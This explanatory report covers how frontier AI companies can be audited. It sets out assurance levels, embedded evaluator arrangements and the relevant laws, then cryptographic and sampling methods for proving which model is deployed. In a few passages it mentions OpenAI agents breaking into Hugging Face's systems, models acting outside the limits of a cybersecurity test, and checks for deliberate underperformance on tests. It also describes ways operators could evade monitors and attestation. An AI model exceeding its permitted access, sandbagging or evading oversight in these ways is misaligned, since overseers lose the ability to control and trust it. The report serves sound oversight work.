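Internal logs and staff interviews show how the company behaves. A log might record that somebody turned off a filter for one customer on 3 May, and an engineer might explain that a sales manager had asked for it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor who has a million documents but nobody to talk to can achieve no more than an auditor who has no documents.

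An auditor who has a model's weights can retrain a copy to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, or study its internal activity for signs that it deliberately does badly in tests. Records of training and computing use can reveal a model that the developer has not disclosed. For example, if a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and its declared projects used 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. Technical access does not replace interviews, because an auditor cannot learn from the weights who is allowed to ignore an alert.

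### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues from January 2026.

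| Level | Time | Access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, detailed safety documents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
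| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Weights and training data, all relevant staff, continuous access to internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Records throughout the infrastructure that nobody can secretly alter, and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

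An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests on one system and reads what the company provides. It might conclude that it found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so it would miss a second, undisclosed system. Some professions would not call this work an audit.

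At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions, asks staff how they made those decisions in practice, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The auditor might report that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its release procedure. Such an audit can reveal that a company was careless or published only its favourable results. The auditor assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is running a sophisticated deception.

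AAL-3 would cover all the company's activities. Several teams, paid by somebody other than the company, would monitor training, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happened. They might confirm, for example, that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. They would still have to assume that their monitoring equipment worked as intended and that at least one team was honest and competent, so a party who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

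AAL-4 assumes that kind of company, with plenty of money and a strong motive. Auditors would dismantle sample chips to look for tampering, visit sites unannounced and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing power. Separate teams would repeat each other's work. Brundage and colleagues call this level of assurance "treaty-grade" and think that checking an agreement between the United States and China might require it. The Trustless Computing Association's certificate, which is meant to satisfy rival governments, would need about the same level.

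The authors recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because assessors can already provide it and it improves on a company's word alone. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon because mistakes about the most capable systems are likely to do more damage. AAL-2 is also the first level at which the auditor mainly checks evidence instead of accepting statements. One example they give of a "most advanced" developer is a company that has released a system in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time.

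The recommendation is sensible, but some of its 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess frontier models and would probably get more work if developers adopted the scheme. The levels also combine depth of access with breadth of scope, so there is no grade for an audit that examines one log signer more thoroughly than AAL-3 requires but covers nothing else in the company.

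### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer's models handle a billion requests a day. About 900 million arrive through the company's own app and programming interface, 80 million through a cloud partner that resells the model, and 20 million from the company's own staff and AI agents. The company tells customers that its misuse monitoring covers all traffic, and the managers who wrote that claim believe it, but the monitoring covers only the 900 million requests from the app and programming interface.

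An AAL-1 auditor sends 1,000 recognisable test requests through the public interface and asks to see each of them in the monitor's records, and all 1,000 are there. If the tests are typical of that route, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of requests on it escape the monitor (3/1,000). The auditor accurately reports that monitoring worked on the public interface during the test and that the company says there are no other routes, but the company's claim is false.

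At AAL-2, the auditor asks engineers which services use the model and compares the number of requests each service handled with the number the monitor received. The auditor's sample includes the cloud partner. The services in the sample handled 980 million requests, but the monitor received only 900 million, so about 8% went unmonitored. The auditor can say that the claim is wrong and why. If the sample did not include internal tools, the auditor would miss the remaining 20 million requests.

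An AAL-3 auditor also has records of the company's computing power. If every request takes about the same amount of computing, the 980 million requests account for only 98% of the work done by the chips that run the models. The auditor traces the other 2% to the company's own agents. Once the company has extended the monitor to all three routes, the auditor could confirm that the monitor covers all known traffic and that an automatic comparison would reveal a new gap within a day. This conclusion holds only if the computing records are genuine.

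The records might not be genuine if the company ran an unmonitored copy of the model for a favoured customer on chips it had left out of its accounts. To rule this out, AAL-4 auditors would need evidence from the hardware and the right to search data centres without warning. They could then report that no more than an agreed amount of traffic went unmonitored, even if the company had tried to hide some. They still could not rule out a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

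None of these auditors has tested how well the monitor detects misuse. The monitor could receive every request and still miss half the dangerous ones. The claim also leaves out traffic from stolen copies of the model, which the company would never see. Before starting work, an auditor at any level should therefore ask the developer to define "traffic" and "covers".

### Why auditors should examine the whole organisation

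Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways in which it happens:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. A company's public chatbot may be well guarded while an internal research model has wider permissions and fewer filters.
- The system changes after the audit. A new tool, a lower filter threshold or a different set of instructions can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.
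- Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help an agent that divides the task into many small steps.
- The auditor checks the wrong boundary. A company may guard its public interface well but store its weights carelessly.

An auditor of the whole company would therefore look at its models, software, computing hardware and decision-making. The authors also want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered every entry that involved frontier AI and caused significant harm.

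Like Dobbe's system-safety objection, their argument is a serious challenge to any plan to certify control subsystems on their own. A certificate for a monitor would be true but almost irrelevant if the dangerous requests took another route. But an opinion on a whole company has to summarise thousands of facts and is hard for anyone else to test. The two approaches work better together, because a component certificate can cover a precise claim about the monitor while the company-wide audit can check for other routes.

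### Internal audit and reviews of safety frameworks

Internal auditors work for the company they examine, but they should report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Typically, engineers run the misuse monitor, a risk team sets the rules for it, and internal auditors test whether both groups do their jobs. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal assurance at AI companies has received much less attention than outside evaluations and safety frameworks.

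Internal auditors can work all year, they already know the systems, and the company can show them secrets with less fear of a leak. They are well placed to notice small changes, such as a new customer whose traffic bypasses the monitor. However, they depend on the company for their salaries and careers, so outsiders cannot treat their findings as independent. An outside auditor can still use their work by repeating a sample of it. If the results match, the outside auditor can spend more time on areas that the internal auditors have not covered.

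Internal and outside auditors can both review whether a company follows its own safety framework. Suppose the framework requires the head of safety to approve every change that loosens a filter. In a year, staff make 100 such changes, five of them without approval. An auditor who checks ten changes at random has a 58% chance of missing all five. Checking 50 reduces that chance to about 3%. An auditor who finds no exceptions should therefore also report how many changes they checked.

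A company could pass a review of this kind by promising little in its framework and keeping those promises, much as a product can earn a high Common Criteria level under a weak security target. The reviewer therefore also needs to compare the framework with outside standards to judge whether it is any good.

### Early reviews and the Hugging Face investigation

The first reviews were narrow. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to find out whether a criminal could make it dangerous. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI restricted the scope of the review, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account for approval.

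In 2025 METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed, though it disputed parts of the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Competitors have the expertise for such tests and a motive to find faults, but they also have commercial reasons to exaggerate those faults or to test each other leniently.

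In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company first gave them two days on site and eventually six. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgment than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details, or was wrong or overconfident. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

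### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The incident led to promises of much deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

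Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Those in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval but have less access than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

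OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and monitoring. It will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward.
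- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to find and correct faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Only the first three resemble audits. Goodfire will help improve the models, which may be valuable, but an auditor that helps build a system ends up checking its own work.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News report the Anthropic terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot.

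| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
| Requests for more | Not described | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports what it asked for and did not get |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Transluce controls the text but may not publish results about internal-only models |
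| What the company may have removed | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". It takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters more than the length of the pilot, because agents inside a company may have wider permissions than any product, and outsiders have no other way to test them.

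Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

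Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right. Transluce's pilot combines AAL-1's time scale with some of the evidence that AAL-2 requires. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, although an audit's level also depends on what the auditors do with their access and how fully they report it.

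### What the law requires

Most legal duties on frontier developers require them to do or disclose certain things, but do not require an outsider to check that they have. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Examination by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, with powers to enforce them since August 2026 | The act requires developers to test the most capable models, and its code of practice generally adds outside evaluators |
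| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 |

The EU act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. Developers who follow it agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception was probably unavoidable when so few evaluators existed, but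 it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

The three American states use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in which a large developer must publish a safety framework and regulators can act if the developer does not follow it. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company that falsely claimed its monitoring covers all traffic could therefore face legal action there, but only if someone discovered that the claim was false.

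*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. Developers know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report also concludes that California must strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Without capable assessors, the state has little means of verifying what the companies tell it.

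Illinois has gone furthest towards verification. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to MS Law Group, the auditor must determine whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for such large companies, so the published summary may have more influence than the fine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the requirement to the audits under the Digital Services Act. If the comparison holds, auditors may again concentrate on paperwork, because they check the company against a framework it wrote itself.

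Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. In early December, the publication Transformer described three other proposals, which would all let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

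The White House accord therefore remains the main national commitment. On 3 December officials and the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on its first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that these controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

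### Objections to frontier audits

Some researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to audit frontier AI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as their scope widens from a model to a system to several agents working together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, adds that test results may reveal little beyond the test setting.

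This objection is strong against audits that try to predict how a model will behave, but weaker against checks on what a company has done. An auditor needs no new science to count the requests that bypassed a monitor or to find out who approved a release. Early audits would be more reliable if they focused on these checks and reported predictions separately.

The shortage of people is harder to overcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and contrasts METR's team with the rotating groups of examiners at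 large banks. Six people each reading 50 transcripts an hour for eight hours a day would need 417 working days to read a million transcripts. AI can read faster, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that people still need to check its conclusions carefully.

A small team can still produce useful evidence about a narrow claim if its report lists what it did not examine. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the METR arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. But Chiodo warns that auditors on long assignments inside a company, who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff, will find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn the systems.

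Developers also have good reason to worry about secrets. A visitor who can copy the weights could do more damage than the audit prevents, and a detailed report on a weakness might teach criminals to exploit it. Tests can cause accidents too. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models acted outside the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Companies considering a merger already solve part of the secrecy problem by letting a small, separate team read confidential files under strict rules. AI auditors can likewise work on monitored computers at the developer's premises, or use secure enclaves to run tests without taking the data away.

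Secrecy also causes problems when auditors publish their reports. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial, not technical. Anthropic lets METR describe the nature of each removal and say whether METR agrees with it. This is a good compromise because readers learn that something is missing, although they still cannot judge the removal for themselves.

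Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that Illinois will require to be audited. Senior engineers' time may cost more than the fee. A start-up with little revenue could not easily afford either, which is a reason to keep the strictest duties for large developers.

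The biggest worry is that audits will give false comfort. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed because of fraud, and the public tends to think that an audit guarantees more than it does. A developer could advertise that independent experts had examined its models when they had visited for six weeks and seen only documents the developer chose. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, its assumptions and the changes that would make it outdated. That would help investors and regulators who read the report, but probably not customers who see only the word "audited".

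The White House accord would be a good place to start, because the published deadlines require a company to hire an auditor but do not specify how thorough the audit must be. If the six signatories announced an assurance level with the auditor's name, the public could at least see whether the auditor had gathered evidence or mainly accepted the company's statements.

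## Proving that the system in use is the one that was audited

Even a thorough audit describes only the version the auditor examined. The operator can replace that version or loosen its filters within minutes, possibly without users or the auditor noticing. An auditor at AAL-2 checks that customers use the model it examined, but only for the period of the audit. Operators could narrow this gap with cryptographic commitments, signed reports from chips, mathematical proofs or random re-runs of logged work.

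### Committing to a version

A cryptographic commitment fixes which version a certificate refers to. The auditor runs the system's files through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, typically of 64 characters. If anyone changes one of a model's billions of numbers, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. The string does not reveal the weights, so the operator can publish it. A certifier could use commitments in three steps:

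1. The auditor hashes the model, the filters, the settings and the code that connects them, and the certifier prints the string on the certificate.
2. The operator posts the string for every version it releases in a public log that nobody can edit, so it cannot show a regulator one list of versions and users another.
3. After an incident, investigators demand the files for that day and check that they match the logged string.

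Hashing is a mature technique and takes little compute. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes. Outsiders have to trust only the hash function. Cryptographers have broken some older hash functions, but not those in common use today.

Short files need more care than large ones because their contents are easier to guess. If a settings file contains only a filter's threshold, between 0.00 and 1.00, an outsider can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches the file's hash. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and giving that number only to the auditor.

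A commitment can also leave out something important. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, by the security company Trail of Bits, that emphasised such gaps. If the hash covers a filter's code but not the start-up option that turns the filter off, the operator can disable the filter without changing the hash. The same problem arises if an auditor hashes a model before the operator compresses it for everyday use, because the compressed model may behave differently.

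The main limitation is that a commitment does not show what the servers are running. An operator could publish the certified string and run something else.

### Signed reports from the chip

Remote attestation connects the published string to a particular machine. It works in five steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies that the key is genuine.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip adds each hash to a running record that later software cannot rewind.
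3. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the record of hashes.
5. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the certified version.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The chip usually combines attestation with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it.

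This technology is already in commercial use. Gloria Z describes systems from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil in which a user's app checks the signed report before sending private data to an AI model. An auditor could run the same check to confirm that every request passes through an approved filter, without reading anyone's messages. The enclave slows the chip modestly. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which output fell by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

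The report describes the software at start-up, so it may not reveal an attacker who takes control of the machine later. The hash is also meaningless to an auditor who cannot connect it to source code. Ideally, anyone could build the program from the published source and get an identical file. Companies rarely achieve this, and it is harder if the source is secret. At TikTok, Oracle's analysts partly avoid this problem by building the software themselves.

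Attestation also covers only the machines, or parts of machines, that the operator presents. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in using attestation to enforce a treaty. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the operator provides genuine reports for 99% of their capacity but hides the other 1%. The hidden part can do 10¹⁷ calculations a second. At that rate, it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ calculations, a limit in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

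Everyone who relies on a report also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controls its signing keys can produce valid reports for software that never ran. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, sometimes through physical access to the machine and sometimes through side effects of how processors work. Locked rooms and software updates help an ordinary cloud company against these attacks, but they do little against a government that owns the building.

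### Running the audit inside an enclave

Attestation can also protect the audit itself. A developer does not want to hand over its weights, and an auditor does not want to reveal test questions that the developer could train on. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge in which neither side has to show the other anything:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image and issues a signed report with a new encryption key.
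2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and marking code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score.
4. It publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to that score.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it only if the hash matches, and signs each answer as coming from the model with that score.

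Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on Amazon's enclaves, which could use only ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The model generated 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. At those rates, a test with 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly 13 days and cost $116, compared with less than three hours and $2.40 on the graphics chip. The price is trivial for an audit, but the delay would be a problem. The researchers expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the cost to about five times that of running without an enclave.

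The size of frontier models is a bigger obstacle. The team compressed the model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics chip. The prototype can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but one model's score only approximates the other's. Frontier models also need many chips, and in June 2026 Gloria Z still considered enclaves on graphics chips less mature than those on ordinary processors.

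A developer and an auditor who trust different manufacturers could repeat the audit on each manufacturer's chips. This would make the result more trustworthy, because a false score would have to appear on every manufacturer's chips, but it would also put the model and the audit questions at greater risk, because a leak in any one enclave would expose them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It lets an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, much as someone could prove they had solved a sudoku without showing the solution. For a feed, the public part would be the hash of the ranking model, the information about a user and a post, and the resulting score, while the model's weights would stay secret. The proof would show that the operator knows weights that match the hash and that these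 weights produce that score.

To make a proof, software first translates the model into equations. If the model divides *a* by *c* and rounds down to *b*, the software requires that *a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, with *r* at least 0 and less than *c*. For 17 divided by 5, the only whole numbers that meet these conditions are *b* = 3 and *r* = 2. A large model produces a vast number of such conditions, so a proof is slow to produce. Checking it is quick because the proof system combines the conditions, which lets the checker test them all together at a few random points, where a false step would almost certainly show up.

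### The attempt to prove Twitter's ranking

Twitter published its ranking code in 2023 without the trained weights. Soon after, *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang et al., 2023) showed how the company could prove that it was using a fixed model. A user who suspected Twitter of hiding a post could ask for proofs of that post's score and of the scores of posts in her feed. If the hidden post scored higher than posts she had seen, something other than the ranking model had kept it out.

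*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) reports proof times for a ranking model of Twitter's design with 48.1 million parameters. A server with 32 virtual processors needed 358.7 seconds to prove each score and 22 milliseconds to check the proof. If a feed chooses from 1,000 candidate posts, proving every score would take that server about four days. Proving five scores for a user who doubts the feed would take half an hour, so spot checks were already feasible in 2024.

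The proof covered only the ranking model. Twitter could still have left a post out of the candidates before ranking, or filtered it out or manually lowered it afterwards. It could also have fed the model false information about the user, because the proof did not check whether the model's inputs were true. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the other stages would need their own proofs. The exercise only demonstrated what Twitter could do.

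*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. The operator commits to its training data and model weights, then proves that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask questions such as whether the data include a certain copyrighted work, and get a proven answer without seeing the data. The total cost was as low as $10 for a simple film recommender and $108 for an image classifier. However, the method reveals the model's architecture, and both models were tiny compared with a frontier model.

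### What proofs cost for large models

Proof systems have quickly become more efficient. The table compares Chen and colleagues' system with three later ones. zkLLM (2024) was designed for language models. *Sable* (2026) and FlashProve are much more recent. *FlashProve-Next* describes FlashProve and builds on it.

| System | Model | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Small GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 virtual processors | Needs up to a terabyte of memory |
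| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one graphics chip for 2,048 tokens | Approximates some of the model's functions |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly thanks to a faster chip | Does not yet keep the weights secret |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, only some of them active for each token | About 72 times the normal time to process the text | Needs a public architecture and a compressed, whole-number version of the model |

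Assessments from before these results now look too pessimistic. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated proofs for AI outputs as needing further research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. It put the extra cost at frontier scale at orders of magnitude more than a business could bear. That is still true for a company that wants to prove every answer, but at FlashProve's rate, proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the work of processing text.

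Some high estimates of proving time also assume, unnecessarily, that each token needs its own proof. *DiFR* (2025) repeats one such calculation, in which zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Once the answer is complete, a prover can instead check the whole text in one pass, which takes zkLLM about 13 minutes.

Published proving times are hard to compare because the systems prove slightly different things on different hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so proving a 500-token answer could take from ten seconds to seven and a half minutes. Checking a proof takes from milliseconds to seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed 15.7 seconds to prove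 a 512-token sample with its smallest model and 130.6 seconds with one about a hundred times larger. That is only about an eightfold increase in proving time, which is encouraging for applying such proofs to frontier models.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, still calls proof systems for language models early-stage infrastructure. Well-studied proof methods rest on widely accepted cryptography, but a mistake in translating the model into equations could make a proof worthless. Rounding is also a problem, because AI chips work with decimals that they round at every step, while proof systems use whole numbers. The proven answer may therefore differ slightly from the one a customer received.

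A valid proof can also give a false impression of how much computing power a model needs. *FlashProve-Next* describes research on hollow models, in which most of the weights are zero or follow a simple pattern. Such a model appears very large but needs little computing power. An auditor who had tested the committed model would notice its poor answers, but a treaty inspector who used proofs to account for a data centre's work might not. The operator could then secretly use the spare capacity for something else.

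### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can check which model is in use without special mathematics by rerunning some of its requests. The operator records each request, the answer, the model version and the settings, and publishes a hash of every record. The inspector chooses records at random only after the hashes are published, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could make sure those records were genuine. The operator then hands over the chosen records, and the inspector runs the same requests through the committed model and compares the answers.

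The arithmetic is the same as for a run of clean tests. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks give 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows the chance for other values.

| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
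|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The total number of records hardly affects how well the checks work. At a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 checks cover one request in 333,000 but work about as well as they would at a service with a million. Checks also add up over time, so an inspector who can make only 100 a day reaches the same 95% in a month if the operator keeps cheating at the same rate.

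However, an operator that falsifies 0.1% of a billion daily records produces a million false records a day. If it hides only 100 requests, 3,000 checks have about one chance in 3,300 of finding any of them. Sampling can therefore expose an operator that routinely uses a cheaper model or switches off a filter for a large customer, but it is almost useless against a single dangerous request and cannot find work that the operator never recorded. If half of the false records pass the comparison, the chance that 3,000 checks detect falsification at the 0.1% rate falls from 95% to 78%.

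Recognising a false record is hard because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which occasionally changes a word in the output. *FlashProve-Next* reports that Verde, a system that forces identical results, slows a single chip by 58% to 98% in high-precision work. *DiFR* instead tests whether an answer is close enough to what the declared model would produce. This takes less computation, but an operator could try to hide a small change within the tolerance.

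Cankaya argues that inspectors can get exact results without slowing the operator. They need to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. Cankaya has shown this with a four-billion-parameter model, but the simulation software is not yet efficient.

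The inspector can also save effort by checking only part of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all intermediate values of a run and then reveals a random path through them. For a model with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the method replaces cryptographic guarantees with the assumption that different models produce distinguishable values, and each check reveals some of the weights.

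Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. Cankaya calculates what zkLLM could do for a company with 200,000 chips and 17 billion requests a day. If the company set aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the total, it could generate proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A day without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which could still mean almost five million violations. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips.

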